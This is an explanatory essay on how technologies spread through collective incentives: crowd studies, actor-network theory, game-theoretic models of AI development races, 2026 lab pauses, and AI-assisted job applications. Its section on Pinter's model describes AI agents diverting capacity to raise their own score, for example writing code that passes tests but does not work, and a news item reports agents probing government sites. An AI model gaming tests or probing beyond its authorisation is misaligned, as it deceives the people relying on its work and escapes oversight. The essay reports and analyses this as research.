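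Rosenberger's analysis identifies who gains and who loses from a design. Any explanation of the design's spread would need this, along with an account of how others respond. Suppose that people sleep on benches in two neighbouring districts and that one council adds armrests. Some of the sleepers move next door, residents there complain more, and the second council now has a stronger reason to add armrests too. Both districts may end up with benches that nobody can lie on, even if the second council had been content with its original benches. Rosenberger's reading of the bench is still correct here, but the design spreads because one council's choice has changed the other's situation.

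Rosenberger's work on school biology traces how a collective practice affects the individual. Pupils in Canada and the United States commonly dissect preserved frogs. Because dissection is the accepted standard, the makers of digital alternatives imitate it, with an onscreen scalpel and a dead-looking frog, and a pupil who dislikes it has to choose between complicity and conscientious objection. This illustrates the downward arrow in Coleman's diagram, where the state of the population determines the individual's options. It also helps explain the fifth link, the persistence of a pattern, since an alternative that copies dissection confirms it as the ideal. Rosenberger's work does not explain how dissection became standard, or how many schools would have to drop it before the rest followed.

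### Crowds on a railway platform

Dameski and colleagues think that going straight from one user to society skips the crowds and groups in between, which they call the meso-level. In their working definition, a crowd is a collection of people doing the same thing in the same place with similar goals, while the members of a group also intend to act together. Their framework, system-phenomenology, replaces the single line between human and object with a "mediation triangle" of individuals, collectives and objects. Each can affect the others, and technology mediates all three relations. One can also affect another through the third, as when a train door affects a passenger through the crowd in front of it.

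They take from systems theory the idea that a collective is irreducible when it makes a difference that the simple sum of its members would not make. To find such a difference, they studied platform 3 at Utrecht Centraal station in the Netherlands, using data from 2017 to 2020. Nineteen sensors have tracked pedestrians there since 2017 over an area of about 450 square metres. The sensors take ten three-dimensional images a second and locate each person to within roughly 5 to 10 centimetres, without identifying anyone.

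Passengers waiting for a train usually gather on both sides of a door and leave a corridor for those getting off. In a study of 5,628 boardings, an algorithm sorted the waiting passengers into a left and a right cluster, drew an outline around each and measured the gap between them. The corridor tended to be narrower when more people were boarding relative to the number getting off.

The researchers also compared a door about 8 metres from the stairs and escalator with one about 20 metres away. At the nearer door, the two waiting clusters were similar in size and shape. At the farther one, the cluster on the side towards the stairs was larger.

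Dameski and colleagues interpret the corridor's width as a balance between the pressure of two crowds. One passenger getting off could hardly push back a waiting crowd, but many together can. They argue that an individual approach struggles to explain this pattern, because it recurs over thousands of boardings by people who vary in mood and character.

The measurements are the best evidence offered in this debate, but the argument from them has a gap. A pattern that survives a complete change of people does not depend on who they are, but it may still depend on something that most of them do. Suppose every passenger comes from the stairs on the left and joins the left-hand cluster unless it is already four people larger than the right-hand one, in which case they walk round to join the right. At a quiet door with six passengers, five end up on the left and one on the right. At a busy door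 with twenty, the split is twelve to eight. The clusters are proportionally more even at the busier door, even though no passenger cares about balance.

Dameski and colleagues give much the same explanation for the real platform. More people reach the door near the stairs, so they fill both sides. They present this as a crowd-level explanation, but each step concerns where an arriving person stops. The invented rule also implies that a distant door should have even clusters whenever it is as busy as the door near the stairs, which the sensors could check.

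Individual motives could produce the corridor too. Some boarders worry about finding a seat, and Dameski and colleagues describe them slowly pressing towards the door. Each step forward improves one person's chances but leaves a little less room for those getting off, who then take longer, so everybody waits. This is an externality, like the coats in the library reading room. How far each boarder moves depends on where the others are standing, so an analyst cannot study them one at a time and add up the results. This is true of any equilibrium among individuals, so it does not show that the crowd is an additional thing with effects of its own.

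The researchers say that they chose a case in which collectives matter a great deal, have not studied how crowds and politics affect each other, and do not regard the individual approach as useless. Of the replies from within postphenomenology, theirs comes closest to prediction. A station manager who knew how many people would board and alight could use the data to estimate the width of the corridor, but that estimate would come from the measurements. A researcher using the triangle would know to look for crowds, but could not have predicted from it whether extra boarders would narrow the corridor or prompt everyone to queue more strictly and leave it wider.

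The setting also limits how far the result generalises. Passengers on a platform see one another and compete for the same few metres of floor, so they affect each other immediately, whereas the general staffs of 1914 were hundreds of kilometres apart and had to guess what the others were doing.

### Actor-network theory and the denial of levels

All these replies assume that there are separate levels to connect. The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour rejected that assumption in their 1981 essay *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, an early statement of what became actor-network theory. They argued that a state or a large company is the same kind of actor as a single person, but has brought many others to act on its behalf and fixed these associations in things that last. They compared humans, who can use walls, contracts and machines to hold an alliance together, with baboons,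 who have little besides their bodies and so must keep renewing it. A ministry is large only as long as its files, salaries and buildings keep thousands of people doing what it needs.

On this view, the step in Coleman's diagram from individual actions to a population outcome consists only of more associations, which a researcher can follow one after another without changing method. Verbeek, in *Artifacts and Attachment*, accepts part of this when he writes that things, as well as social relations and institutions, hold societies together. But the two schools study different things. As Ritter notes, postphenomenologists keep the distinction between subject and object so that they can describe first-person experience, whereas Latour thought that phenomenologists put too much stress on human sources of agency. For the telescope, actor-network theory has the advantage because a researcher can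 start with Galileo at the eyepiece and go on to his printer, patrons and opponents.

Callon and Latour's main example is a dispute over electric cars in France in the 1970s. The state electricity company, Électricité de France, announced that electric vehicles would replace petrol ones and that Renault would do little more than build the bodies. For a while the company could claim to speak for consumers, cities and the batteries that engineers were expected to perfect soon. Renault's engineers then attacked these claims, and the project lost its support. Callon and Latour did not explain the result by the size of the two companies, because the companies were fighting over how large each of them would be.

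The idea of durable associations contributes to the fifth link by explaining why a habit that people have built into a train schedule or a shared database is harder to give up than one that rests on a verbal agreement. It is harder to use for prediction, because the usual evidence that an association was strong is that it held. Before the dispute, the electricity company's alliance looked solid. To see its weakness in advance, an analyst would have needed a separate measure, such as what Renault stood to lose by going along with the plan and what it stood to lose by refusing.

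Callon and Latour's account also works best where one actor enlists the others and speaks for them. The readers who came to the library at eight had no leader, and none of them spoke for the rest. Two states in an arms race can keep each other building for decades although neither has enlisted the other. An actor-network theorist could learn how each government finds out what the other is doing by tracing the missiles, budgets and intelligence reports that connect them. To predict whether they will keep building, the theorist would also need to know what each government expects to lose if it stops first.

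## How cheaper actions change incentives among firms and states

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It starts from the payoffs, which are what each side gains or loses under every combination of choices. From these, an analyst can work out the third and fourth of the five links: how one actor's cheaper action changes others' payoffs, and where behaviour settles once everyone has responded. The analyst must estimate the payoffs by other means, and for AI companies and governments those estimates are mostly guesses.

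### Two firms that test or rush

Suppose two firms are about to release competing products, and each can test its product first or rush it out. If both test, each earns 6. If only one rushes, it earns 5, because repairs and refunds cost it more than its new customers bring in, and the firm that tests earns 4. If both rush, each earns 3. Now suppose a new tool, perhaps a program that writes code, saves a firm that rushes an amount *s*.

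| A firm's earnings | The other tests | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 6 | 4 |
| It rushes | 5 + *s* | 3 + *s* |

In both columns, a firm earns *s* − 1 more by rushing than by testing. When *s* is below 1, both firms still test, so the tool changes nothing except the cost of rushing. When *s* is above 1, both rush, whatever each expects the other to do. At *s* = 2 each earns 5, which is less than either earned before the tool existed, although the tool lowered none of the figures in the table. The firms are now in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better with one choice whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both chose differently. The two clinics that kept their records closed were in the same position.

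A firm that switches to rushing gains *s* − 1 and costs its rival 2, whether the rival tests or rushes. The firm ignores this externality and rushes as soon as *s* passes 1, but rushing raises the two firms' combined earnings only when *s* is above 3. Each firm's earnings therefore drop from 6 to about 4 when the tool becomes just good enough to use, and return to 6 only when it is three times as good. A study of how much easier the tool makes rushing would show steady improvement over the same range.

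As with the clinics, promises would not work but a fine would. Charging firms 2 for each rush would restore testing and still leave them free to rush when *s* is above 3.

### When trust is enough

If late products found few buyers, so that a firm that tests while its rival rushes earned 2 instead of the 4 in the table, each firm without the tool would do best by matching its rival. Testing would earn 6 rather than 5 when the rival tests, and rushing would earn 3 rather than 2 when the rival rushes. There are then two equilibria, one where both firms test and one where both rush, and both firms prefer the first. Economists call this an assurance game, and the two governments in the railway example were also playing one.

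Each firm's choice now depends on how much it trusts the other to test. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the other will test. Testing has the higher expected payoff if 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) + *s*, which simplifies to *p* > (1 + *s*)/2. Without the tool, the firm needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will test. At *s* = 0.5 it needs to be more than 75% sure, and at *s* = 0.9 more than 95% sure. Once *s* passes 1, even certainty is not enough, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

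A tool that saves 0.5 leaves the original pair of firms as they were, but makes the new pair's caution much more fragile. The form of the game also determines which remedies work. In the assurance game, a firm that becomes confident its rival will be cautious wants to be cautious too, so inspections, promises and a record of past restraint can help. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not make rushing any less attractive, so only changing the payoffs will stop it.

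Writers can easily assume that a race has the form of a particular game without arguing for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, which it presents as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side should go fast whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The last argument requires a rival who can observe and respond, which is impossible in a game that both sides play once and at the same moment.

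### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of one-time race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI does not, there is a disaster.

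A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, since giving up all precautions adds only one point to a team's score.

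Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly cuts its safety level raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times its safety level. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the damage its own carelessness might do.

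Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when all capabilities are public. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak compensates by dropping precautions. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows, because otherwise the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut precautions and overtake it. But if skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. And if skill matters a lot and each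 team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, which would lower *n* and *e*. These recommendations depend on the assumption of a single prize for the first to finish. They also depend on teams choosing their precautions once, so that nobody can see a rival slow down and do the same. (Evolutionary models of the race, such as *To regulate or not* (2019), drop the assumption that teams calculate an equilibrium.)

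### Stopping where a rival can see it

Races between companies last for years, and each company watches the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but technology already built adds no risk.

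If a firm's rival has already stopped development, continuing for a little longer raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them entirely, so the firm stops when the risk is larger than the percentage gain. If another year of development would permanently raise its profits by 30% and carry a 20% chance of ruin, the firm continues, because its expected profits would be 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times what they would be if it stopped. These firms count only their own profits, so they would make the same decision even if a disaster would also kill bystanders.

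When the risk is smaller than the gain, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is larger, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues, so each needs assurance that the other will stop. Greater danger can therefore make cooperation easier.

Whether two racing firms stop before disaster depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, a firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

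In the main example, this equilibrium exists when news arrives at a rate below *r*α/(λ − α + β). Here α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, λ is the risk of disaster and *r* is the firms' impatience. With *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the critical rate is 1/15, or one report every fifteen units of time on average. If firms are more impatient or gain more from development, news must arrive faster to rule out the equilibrium. If the technology is more dangerous, slower news is enough.

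Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster news makes stopping first less risky, but it also reduces the loss from continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. At some levels of trust, speeding up the news eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together, and only much faster news makes it safe for either to stop first.

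Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it often makes one safer. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and so how much safety they can maintain and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspector who publishes every laboratory's capabilities provides the first kind of information, and one who confirms that a training run has not begun provides the second.

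A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. If the leader pauses, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, which takes six months if the leader is 3 units ahead and safety advances by half a unit a month. Among equilibria that depend on the current state of the race, the only one at low levels of risk is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safety research and then waits, while a firm that is behind always races. If firms can hide their latest systems for a time, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build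 a longer lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion: if being first brings a large enough advantage, rivals race however big the shared catastrophe is. If a rival is going to deploy its system anyway, the disaster can hit a firm whether or not that firm deploys its own. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect the firm's decision, but the prize for being first still does. The main difference between this result and those of Fudenberg and Koh is whether one firm's restraint changes what the other does. When it does, a larger disaster is a stronger reason to hold back.

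### Firms that never watch each other

Two rivals are a special case. Most firms that adopt a cheap new tool are too small to affect one another individually, but their combined choices still affect them all through prices and shared risks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a November paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy of many identical firms that deploy AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own.

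Each firm gives its agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, then hires workers and combines their labor with the agent's useful output. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score that the owner does not care about. The agent can therefore divert capacity from useful work to raising its score, for example by writing code that passes tests but does not work. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

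Falling wages limit diversion. When AI agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because profit counts in the agent's objective, diversion becomes less attractive. The common risk makes diversion relatively more attractive, because as a loss becomes more likely, firms can expect to keep less of their profit, but the agent's score does not change.

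In one of Pinter's examples, these forces balance at three levels of diversion, about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. By his formula, the probability of the common loss is about 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest. The middle level is unstable because small errors in what agents expect of one another grow around it, whereas they die out around the other two. The firms, the technology and the agents' objectives are the same at 3% and at 87%. The example closely resembles an assurance game, since widespread diversion is sustained by the expectation that others will divert.

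Owners add to the problem when they buy capacity, because each treats wages and the common risk as given, although together they raise both. In another example, they install a capacity of 1, when 0.86 would be best for human welfare. The effect can reverse in an economy with two sectors. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce and expensive, which draws software firms' agents back to useful work and may reduce total diversion. So Pinter's model gives no general reason to tax AI capacity everywhere.

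Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameters, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. He treats this as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because it relies on answers from language models, not observations of firms.

### The security dilemma

States have no court that can reliably enforce their agreements. In the security dilemma, a government that arms itself for protection makes its neighbours less safe, and when they arm in reply, everyone may end up less secure than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma becomes worse as attack becomes easier relative to defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, summarise his argument that the easier offence is, the more threatened states should feel, and the more inclined they should be to attack first to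 remove the threat. Easier attack lowers a peaceful state's payoff from restraint when the other side shows none, as the shrinking market did for the firm that tested, so restraint requires more trust.

Nuclear forces can show the same sudden change as the two firms. Suppose a state owns 200 missiles, and 20 survivors would be enough to deter an attack. If better sensors raise the share that its rival can find and destroy from 50% to 85%, 30 missiles survive and deterrence holds. At 95%, only ten survive and the state can no longer rely on striking back, the danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. The state could double its arsenal to 400, so that 20 would again survive, or plan to launch at the first warning. Both responses are defensive, but the larger arsenal threatens the rival, and planning to launch early means a false alarm could start a war.

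Defensive technology can have this effect too. In the example, if the sensors find 85% of the missiles and the rival can also shoot down half of the 30 that survive, only 15 get through and deterrence fails. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a forum post about favouring defensive technologies, gives anti-ballistic missiles as an example of a destabilising defence. It argues that the effect of any offence-defence balance depends more on strategic interaction and geopolitics than on the technology.

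### A balance that changes direction

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more, as they would if AI made their weapons or software tools cheaper. In their clearest model, an attacker benefits from software flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. Suppose a system contains ten flaws and each side independently finds *x* of them at random. On average, the attacker will have found *x*(10 − *x*)/10 flaws that the defender has missed. This number rises from 1.6 when each side finds two flaws to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when both find all ten.

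In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, more investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The attacker can strike at ten points along a front, and must outnumber the defender by more than two to one at a point to break through there. Only a limited force, counted here as one unit, can fight at each point. If each side has two units, the defender can put only 0.2 units at every point, so the attacker can mass its force at two points and get 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender can put half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop even a full unit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It arises when the attacker can strike only a finite number of places, so a defender with enough resources can cover them all.

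In this model, the same improvement in finding flaws can favour attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another. The model assumes that developers introduce no new flaws in the meantime, which is doubtful for software that grows every day. It also leaves out the possibility, noted by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

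The model is hard to apply because one of its inputs, the original number of flaws, is unknown. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Without knowing how many flaws those systems had to begin with, we cannot tell whether Anthropic has passed the point at which more searching favours it as the defender.

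*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they are worst off when offence has an intermediate advantage. Deterring an attack is then expensive, and the wars that do break out are large. When offence has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. On this account, a technology that reduced a very strong offensive advantage to an intermediate one could leave both states worse off.

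### What AI companies did in 2026

The conduct of the leading AI developers in 2026 is a weak test of the race models, because firms in a prisoner's dilemma and distrustful firms in an assurance game both race. If a firm became sure that its rivals had stopped, it would also stop in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would use the opportunity to get ahead.

What company leaders said in January fits an assurance game, but it could also fit a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers did not commit either company to anything,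 and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to give the same ones, since it too would like its rivals to pause. Amodei's remark about enforcement also hints at a prisoner's dilemma, because firms in an assurance game would need no enforcement if they could verify one another's restraint.

*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had revised its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge suited a firm that does better by being cautious whatever others do, like the two firms when the tool saved less than 1. The new rule makes caution depend on rivals, which rules out that simplest case but fits both the prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game with little trust. It also resembles the pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating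 against Catastrophe*, in which only a firm that is ahead waits.

The July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. The request makes most sense in an assurance game, where being able to check that a rival is slowing down could be enough for a developer to slow down too. But most signatories do not run AI companies, so their support for slower development is not evidence of what the companies would gain from it.

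On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had called for it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Firms in an assurance game might try to move from one equilibrium to the other by making matching statements like these, since each needs to hear that the rest are willing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) cautioned in its headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. None of the statements committed a firm to a date or a limit that its rivals could check.

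OpenAI's pause later that month can be explained without either game. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had discovered that its systems were harder to control than it thought, which makes rushing worse for OpenAI itself and so lowers *s* in the table above. A firm may then stop regardless of what others do. The pause is evidence against the claim that no company will ever stop alone, but we can learn little from it about how OpenAI would respond to a rival's restraint.

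On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing, because each firm's payoff from rushing is the same after signing as before. In an assurance game it could help if the auditors' findings reached the other firms, but auditors who report only to a company's own board would do little to reassure its rivals.

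The clearest test so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the reason was safety and security. According to UA.News, the delay will last at least six weeks, no incident caused it, and smaller research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

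A firm that believed it was in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not do this unless it lost very little by delaying, and it may lose little in six weeks. Anthropic may also gain from the safety work itself, in which case its decision is closer to OpenAI's September pause than to an offer that rivals might match. Amodei himself concluded that voluntary steps would not be enough and that only a law could make everyone comply, which is the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma.

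OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Firms would have to show adequate protection before moving up a level. The longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that OpenAI researchers want the industry to agree on common safety rules, because otherwise careful companies will lose to reckless ones. Those careful companies are in the position of the tester who earns 4 or 2 while a rival rushes. OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

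Competition law complicates both remedies. Authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Firms in an assurance game would normally solve their problem by talking, but competition law may discourage them from doing so.

There is also a financial explanation for the restraint. Each new model costs more than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that slower development would benefit the laboratories because investors could more easily see how they will make money. Each firm would still be tempted to go faster while the others hold back. But the gain from joint restraint would come partly from lower spending, so the companies could want to slow down even if doing so did little for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the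 industry needs to slow down, though his company sells the chips and would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models.

Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors did not expect rivals to exploit the delay, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and MSCI added them to an index. The other laboratories' actions before January will be more informative. If they postpone their own large training runs, and Anthropic can confirm it, the assurance game will be the better description. The prisoner's dilemma will be the better description if they use the weeks to pull ahead, and Anthropic's February rule would then give it a reason not to wait again.

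## How signals lose their value when anyone can produce them

A company can publicly promise to slow down just as easily whether or not it means to, so rivals learn little from the promise. They learn more if the company postpones an expensive training run, because a company set on winning would be less willing to do that. Economists call such an act a signal, meaning something a person or firm does to convince others of a quality they cannot observe directly. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence, using education as his main example, explained that a signal is believable only if people who lack the quality would not find it worth the money or effort to copy.

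A technology that makes a signal easy for everyone to produce can remove the reason to believe it, even if each user is pleased with the result. Job applications are a good case to study because online marketplaces record who wrote what, how long it took and whom the employer hired.

### A letter worth two hours

Suppose an employer is looking for able programmers and half the applicants are able. Applicants have a better chance of the job if the employer thinks they are able rather than weak, and each would work up to two hours for that advantage. A letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant one hour to write and a weaker one three. If the employer believes that everyone who sends such a letter is able, able applicants will write one, but weaker applicants won't because three hours is more than the advantage is worth to them. The employer's belief is therefore correct, and nobody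 has a reason to change.

Then a writing tool cuts the time a letter takes to 0.1 hours for able applicants and 0.3 hours for weaker ones. Able applicants are still three times as fast, but weaker applicants now find a letter well worth writing too. Everyone sends a tailored letter, so the letters no longer help the employer tell able applicants from weaker ones. Each sender has an even chance of being able, so sending a letter is now worth one hour rather than two. Applicants still have to write letters, because the employer would assume that an applicant without one was weak.

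The table gives each applicant's net gain in hours, counting a weak applicant who sends no letter as zero.

| | Nobody has the tool | Only this applicant has it | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicant | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Weaker applicant | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

A researcher who gave the tool to one applicant would see only the change from the first column to the second and report large gains for both types. When everyone has the tool, weaker applicants keep less than half of their gain, and able applicants end up slightly worse off than before it existed. None of the columns show the employer's loss. If 60% of applicants were able instead of half, a letter would be worth 1.2 hours and able applicants would also end up better off than before (1.1), so only the employer would lose.

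Everyone would be a little better off if all applicants stopped writing letters, since the letters no longer distinguish anybody. But an applicant who stopped alone would lose the credit for an hour's work to save a few minutes.

### When employers ask for more

The example assumes a letter of fixed length. An employer who can ask for more writing can restore the signal, and the effort this takes depends on how the tool affects the gap between applicants. To put off a weaker applicant, the employer must ask for enough writing to take them two hours. Before the tool, two-thirds of a letter was enough, and it took an able applicant 40 minutes. If the tool makes both types ten times as fast, the employer must ask for ten times as much text. Able applicants still spend 40 minutes, and the employer has ten times as much to read.

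If the tool helps weaker applicants more, so that a letter takes them 0.4 hours and an able applicant 0.3, the employer must demand five letters' worth of text, which takes an able applicant an hour and a half. Although each page takes less time to write, able applicants spend more than twice as long proving themselves as they did before. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives this effect in a model where a company sells writing assistance to applicants. Even when employers can still tell able applicants from weaker ones perfectly, the extra writing can take more effort than the tool saves.

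### What happened on Freelancer.com

Two groups of economists have looked for these effects on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In April 2023 the company added a tool that drafts a proposal in one click from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) compared about 33,000 coding jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with about 28,000 posted between then and July 2024. They used a language model to score the proposals, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job, and click records to estimate how long each took to write.

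Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. A worker whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between applicants) gained as much as if they had cut their price by $26, when the average bid was $149. A given worker scored higher on proposals they spent longer writing, and workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued signs that the applicant had thought about the specific job, but clear English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills had no detectable value by themselves. The average proposal took only about a minute and a half, so a tool that saved two minutes was enough to stop proposals from working as signals.

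By the spring of 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only as much as a $15 price cut, even though scores had become more spread out. Each extra point was worth about a third of what it had been. A higher score also no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The later sample has only 1,659 completed hires, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one, but the earlier estimate falls outside the later one's margin of error. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's tool, those that took longer to write had lower scores.

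These results compare two periods, and other things changed between them. For example, AI may have altered which jobs employers outsource. Still, the timing points to AI, because the advantage of a high-scoring proposal began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and shrank further after the site launched its own tool. A proposal three points higher on the 18-point scale improved a worker's chance of being chosen by 30% to 40% beforehand and by about 10% afterwards.

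Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the eight months around the tool's launch. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans received it, so the others could serve as a comparison group. They followed 18,248 workers who applied both before and after the launch, and measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it by 1.31. Workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, so the tool narrowed the gap between applicants, as in the second invented case above.

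Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by about 0.4 percentage points from a base of 7.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues concluded that individual workers "clearly benefit". In their November 2026 revision, they call the result suggestive, because it would disappear if the two groups' callback rates would have followed slightly different trends even without access.

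The effect on the market is more robust. Across more than five million applications, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch, although workers used the tool for only 17% of applications. The link fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, but it also fell by 36% for letters written without it. The second drop is an externality on people who never used the tool, since employers could not be sure that a well-tailored letter was the worker's own. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% for newcomers.

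This part of the study has no comparison group because every applicant faced the same employers. GPT-4, a more capable model behind ChatGPT, also came out a month before the site launched its tool, so the tool may not account for the whole fall.

### Why users looked better off

Comparing workers who have the tool with workers who don't can't detect this loss. Both groups' letters became less persuasive, and subtracting one group's results from the other's removes any effect they share. Part of the measured gain may also come at the expense of the comparison group, because only one applicant gets each job. If ten workers with the tool get jobs that would otherwise have gone to ten workers without it, the gap between the groups grows by twenty jobs, but the total number of jobs filled stays the same.

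Cui and colleagues modelled this in an earlier version of their paper. In the model, each letter's quality depends on the worker's ability, some luck and, for workers with the tool, a fixed boost. Employers know that the tool exists but not who has it, so they discount every letter by the probability that it contains the boost. In their simulation, half the workers have the tool and three workers apply for each job. Workers with the tool do better than before, while those without it do worse. Among those without it, the most able lose the most, because they relied most on their letters.

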